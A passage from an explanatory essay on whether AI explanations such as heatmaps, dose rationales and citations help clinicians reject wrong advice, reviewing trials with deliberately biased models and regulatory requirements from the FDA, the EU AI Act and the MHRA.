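These replies don't fully answer the objection. An auditor with months to work and thousands of cases can follow up a suspicious explanation, as in the heart failure example, but Ghassemi and colleagues are mainly concerned with the clinician who has one patient and one explanation. An experiment can measure whether explanations help that clinician reject bad advice.

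### 457 clinicians and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran that experiment in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays and test results, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

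Two cases came without AI and gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. Six came with a model's predictions, three of them from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for instance, rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The table shows the change from baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

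| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps might have slightly reduced accuracy or recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. The study therefore provides no good evidence that they helped, but it also doesn't show that they had no effect.

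Some later accounts are less careful. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which argues for verifying AI instead of explaining it, cites the 9.1-point fall with explanations but not the larger fall without them. A reader could therefore conclude that the heatmaps caused the fall.

The heatmaps did contain the clue that clinicians needed. The University of Michigan describes one that highlighted bone density, a sign of age, for a patient who did not have pneumonia. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, said a clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating". A written explanation such as "rated likely because the patient appears to be over 80" might have been easier to reject, but the study did not test one.

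The same heatmaps could be far more useful to someone reviewing the model before its release. Each clinician saw three predictions from a biased model, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. A reviewer could compare hundreds of images, see that the model kept using the bones, and investigate why.

On these figures, a model with heatmaps would raise average accuracy as long as fewer than about a third of its predictions were biased, since 4.4 / (4.4 + 9.1) ≈ 0.33. A hospital could therefore record an overall improvement while its patients over 80 received worse diagnoses than before.

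### Trials since 2025

Newer studies mostly confirm that explanations add little benefit beyond the AI's advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap-like explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

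He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested advice on insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Eight clinicians chose doses for the same 40 cases in three rounds, at least a week apart. The researchers compared their choices with those of three specialists:

| | No AI | Suggested dose | Dose and explanation |
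|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Explanations did not significantly reduce the error compared with the suggested dose alone. The clinicians may also have done better in the final round because they had seen the cases before. In another ten cases, the researchers secretly replaced the explanations with false ones, made by shuffling the reasons and their effects. This weakened the benefit of the AI and sometimes reversed it, particularly for clinicians with one to three years' experience, who had also gained the most from the real explanations.

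The proper explanations also raise a problem. He and colleagues first calculated how each input affected the suggested dose, then added penalties that pushed the explanations towards established medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had dropped from 6 units to 3 the day before, and their glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation listed this combination as a reason for less insulin, which is medically wrong, and the revised one listed it as a reason for more.

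The penalties changed the explanation but not the model that chose the dose. The revision improved the explanation if the original was a calculation error, but hid a hazard if the model was lowering the dose for a bad reason. Specialists judged 74.3% of the revised items fully correct, up from 52.5%, but they were judging whether the items agreed with medical knowledge, which measures plausibility. A safety case would also need the unrevised explanations and a test of the dosing model with the inputs they cite changed.

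Explanations in words can persuade people as well as charts do. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

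The average conceals a large difference in how they treated wrong advice:

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician held firm | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

A passage can be about the right disease without establishing the answer, and Chanda and colleagues think this false appearance of support misled physicians. The data can't prove this, partly because only 48 decisions involved a physician who was right and a system that was wrong. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already convinced by it may have been more inclined to call a passage supportive. Every participant saw citations, so the study can't show how they would have done without them.

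The form of an explanation seems to affect how accurately physicians diagnose. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians viewed one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each type of explanation. Across all types, they trusted half of the incorrect diagnoses. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses. The best type, a box drawn around the relevant area with a written report, still resulted in 32% false and 20% partly false diagnoses. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues, in which explanations that pointed to features of the individual X-ray improved radiologists' accuracy more than comparisons with typical examples did.

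Some evidence is more favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a study that deliberately mixed correct and incorrect AI recommendations. Clinicians who saw explanations did better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. However, the review also lists this study among three in which clinicians' reliance on the AI was sometimes associated with over-reliance or a related bias, so some clinicians may still have trusted the AI too much despite the better overall result.

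A firmer answer would need larger studies of how clinicians respond to wrong advice. If clinicians resist wrong advice 65% of the time without explanations, researchers would need about 138 such decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 80% at the usual 5% significance level, even if every decision were independent. Chanda and colleagues propose varying the correctness of the answer and the quality of the evidence separately, which would show whether apparent support causes people to give in to wrong advice.

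### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices in 2021. Principle 7 covers how well the human and the AI perform as a team, and principle 9 covers the information that users receive. In June 2024 the regulators added guidance on transparency, asking makers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and limitations, and its logic where available. A maker can follow these principles without explaining each output, and neither document is binding.

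In January 2025 the FDA released draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), it covers what makers should submit for approval and how they should design, develop, deploy and maintain such devices. The guidance is still a draft, and the FDA has put the final version on the "B-list" of its guidance agenda, for documents it intends to publish if resources permit. Even the final version would not be binding.

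The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that supports clinicians' decisions from the US definition of a medical device. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. It also requires that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Jabbour's results are a reason for caution about this requirement, since clinicians may be shown the basis for a recommendation and still miss what is wrong with it.

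The EU AI Act will be binding, and its Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help to identify risks and monitor the system in use, and the organisation using it must generally keep them for at least six months. For the invented pump, the records could naturally include readings, predictions and suspended doses.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. They must also, "where applicable", describe any technical means of explaining its output. A maker can therefore comply without explaining each output, as long as users can interpret the output in other ways.

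| EU requirement | Starts for systems on the Act's own list of high-risk uses, such as emergency triage | Starts for medical devices that need outside approval |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12, records | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 13, information for users | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

These are the postponed dates, set at the same time as the new date for two-person checks of face matches. The date for medical devices could in effect still change, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the devices to a part of the Act where these articles would not apply directly.

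Article 86 comes closest to giving people a right to an explanation of a single decision. They can ask an organisation to explain the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them, but only if the system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. This excludes devices that count as high-risk only because they need medical approval.

Britain is still working out its approach. The MHRA runs the AI Airlock, a programme that tests its rules with developers of real devices. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* covers seven candidates between April 2025 and March 2026. Regulators, clinicians and companies discussed explainability at an earlier workshop, but the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* states that it is not a formal policy position. Gigiu suggests trying out the NHS framework in the Airlock.

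### How a reviewer or hospital could use explanations

A reviewer deciding whether to approve an advisory device could first check its accuracy for each group of patients, then use explanations to decide what else to test. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* suggests comparing the most influential inputs in correct and incorrect predictions. If a sepsis model's false alarms depended heavily on age, the reviewer could ask for a separate test on older patients. The checklist warns that the same inputs may dominate both kinds of prediction, so the comparison can miss a fault.

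If the maker claims that explanations help clinicians catch errors, the reviewer should ask for a trial that includes wrong advice. The trial should report separately how often clinicians followed correct advice and how often they followed incorrect advice, with and without explanations. For a pump, a more relevant trial would show users false sensor readings and record how many did a finger-prick test and what they did next.

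A hospital has to ask how an AI tool would work with its own patients and staff. *From Algorithm to Bedside* gives clinicians seven questions for judging such a tool, including what decision it changes, whether the researchers studied similar patients, and what happens when the model is wrong. A hospital considering the insulin-dose adviser could run it for a few weeks with its suggestions hidden from the staff who set the doses. Specialists could then review every suggestion that differed from the actual dose by more than 20%, seeing the explanation only after they had made up their own minds.

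The hospital would also have to give clinicians time to disagree. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites work arguing that clinicians can provide oversight only if they have the knowledge, mental space, authority and opportunity to intervene. It also mentions another remedy, withholding some of the system's recommendations to reduce over-reliance. An insulin adviser, for example, might show no dose when the patient is unlike those in the training data, so that the clinician has to work it out independently.
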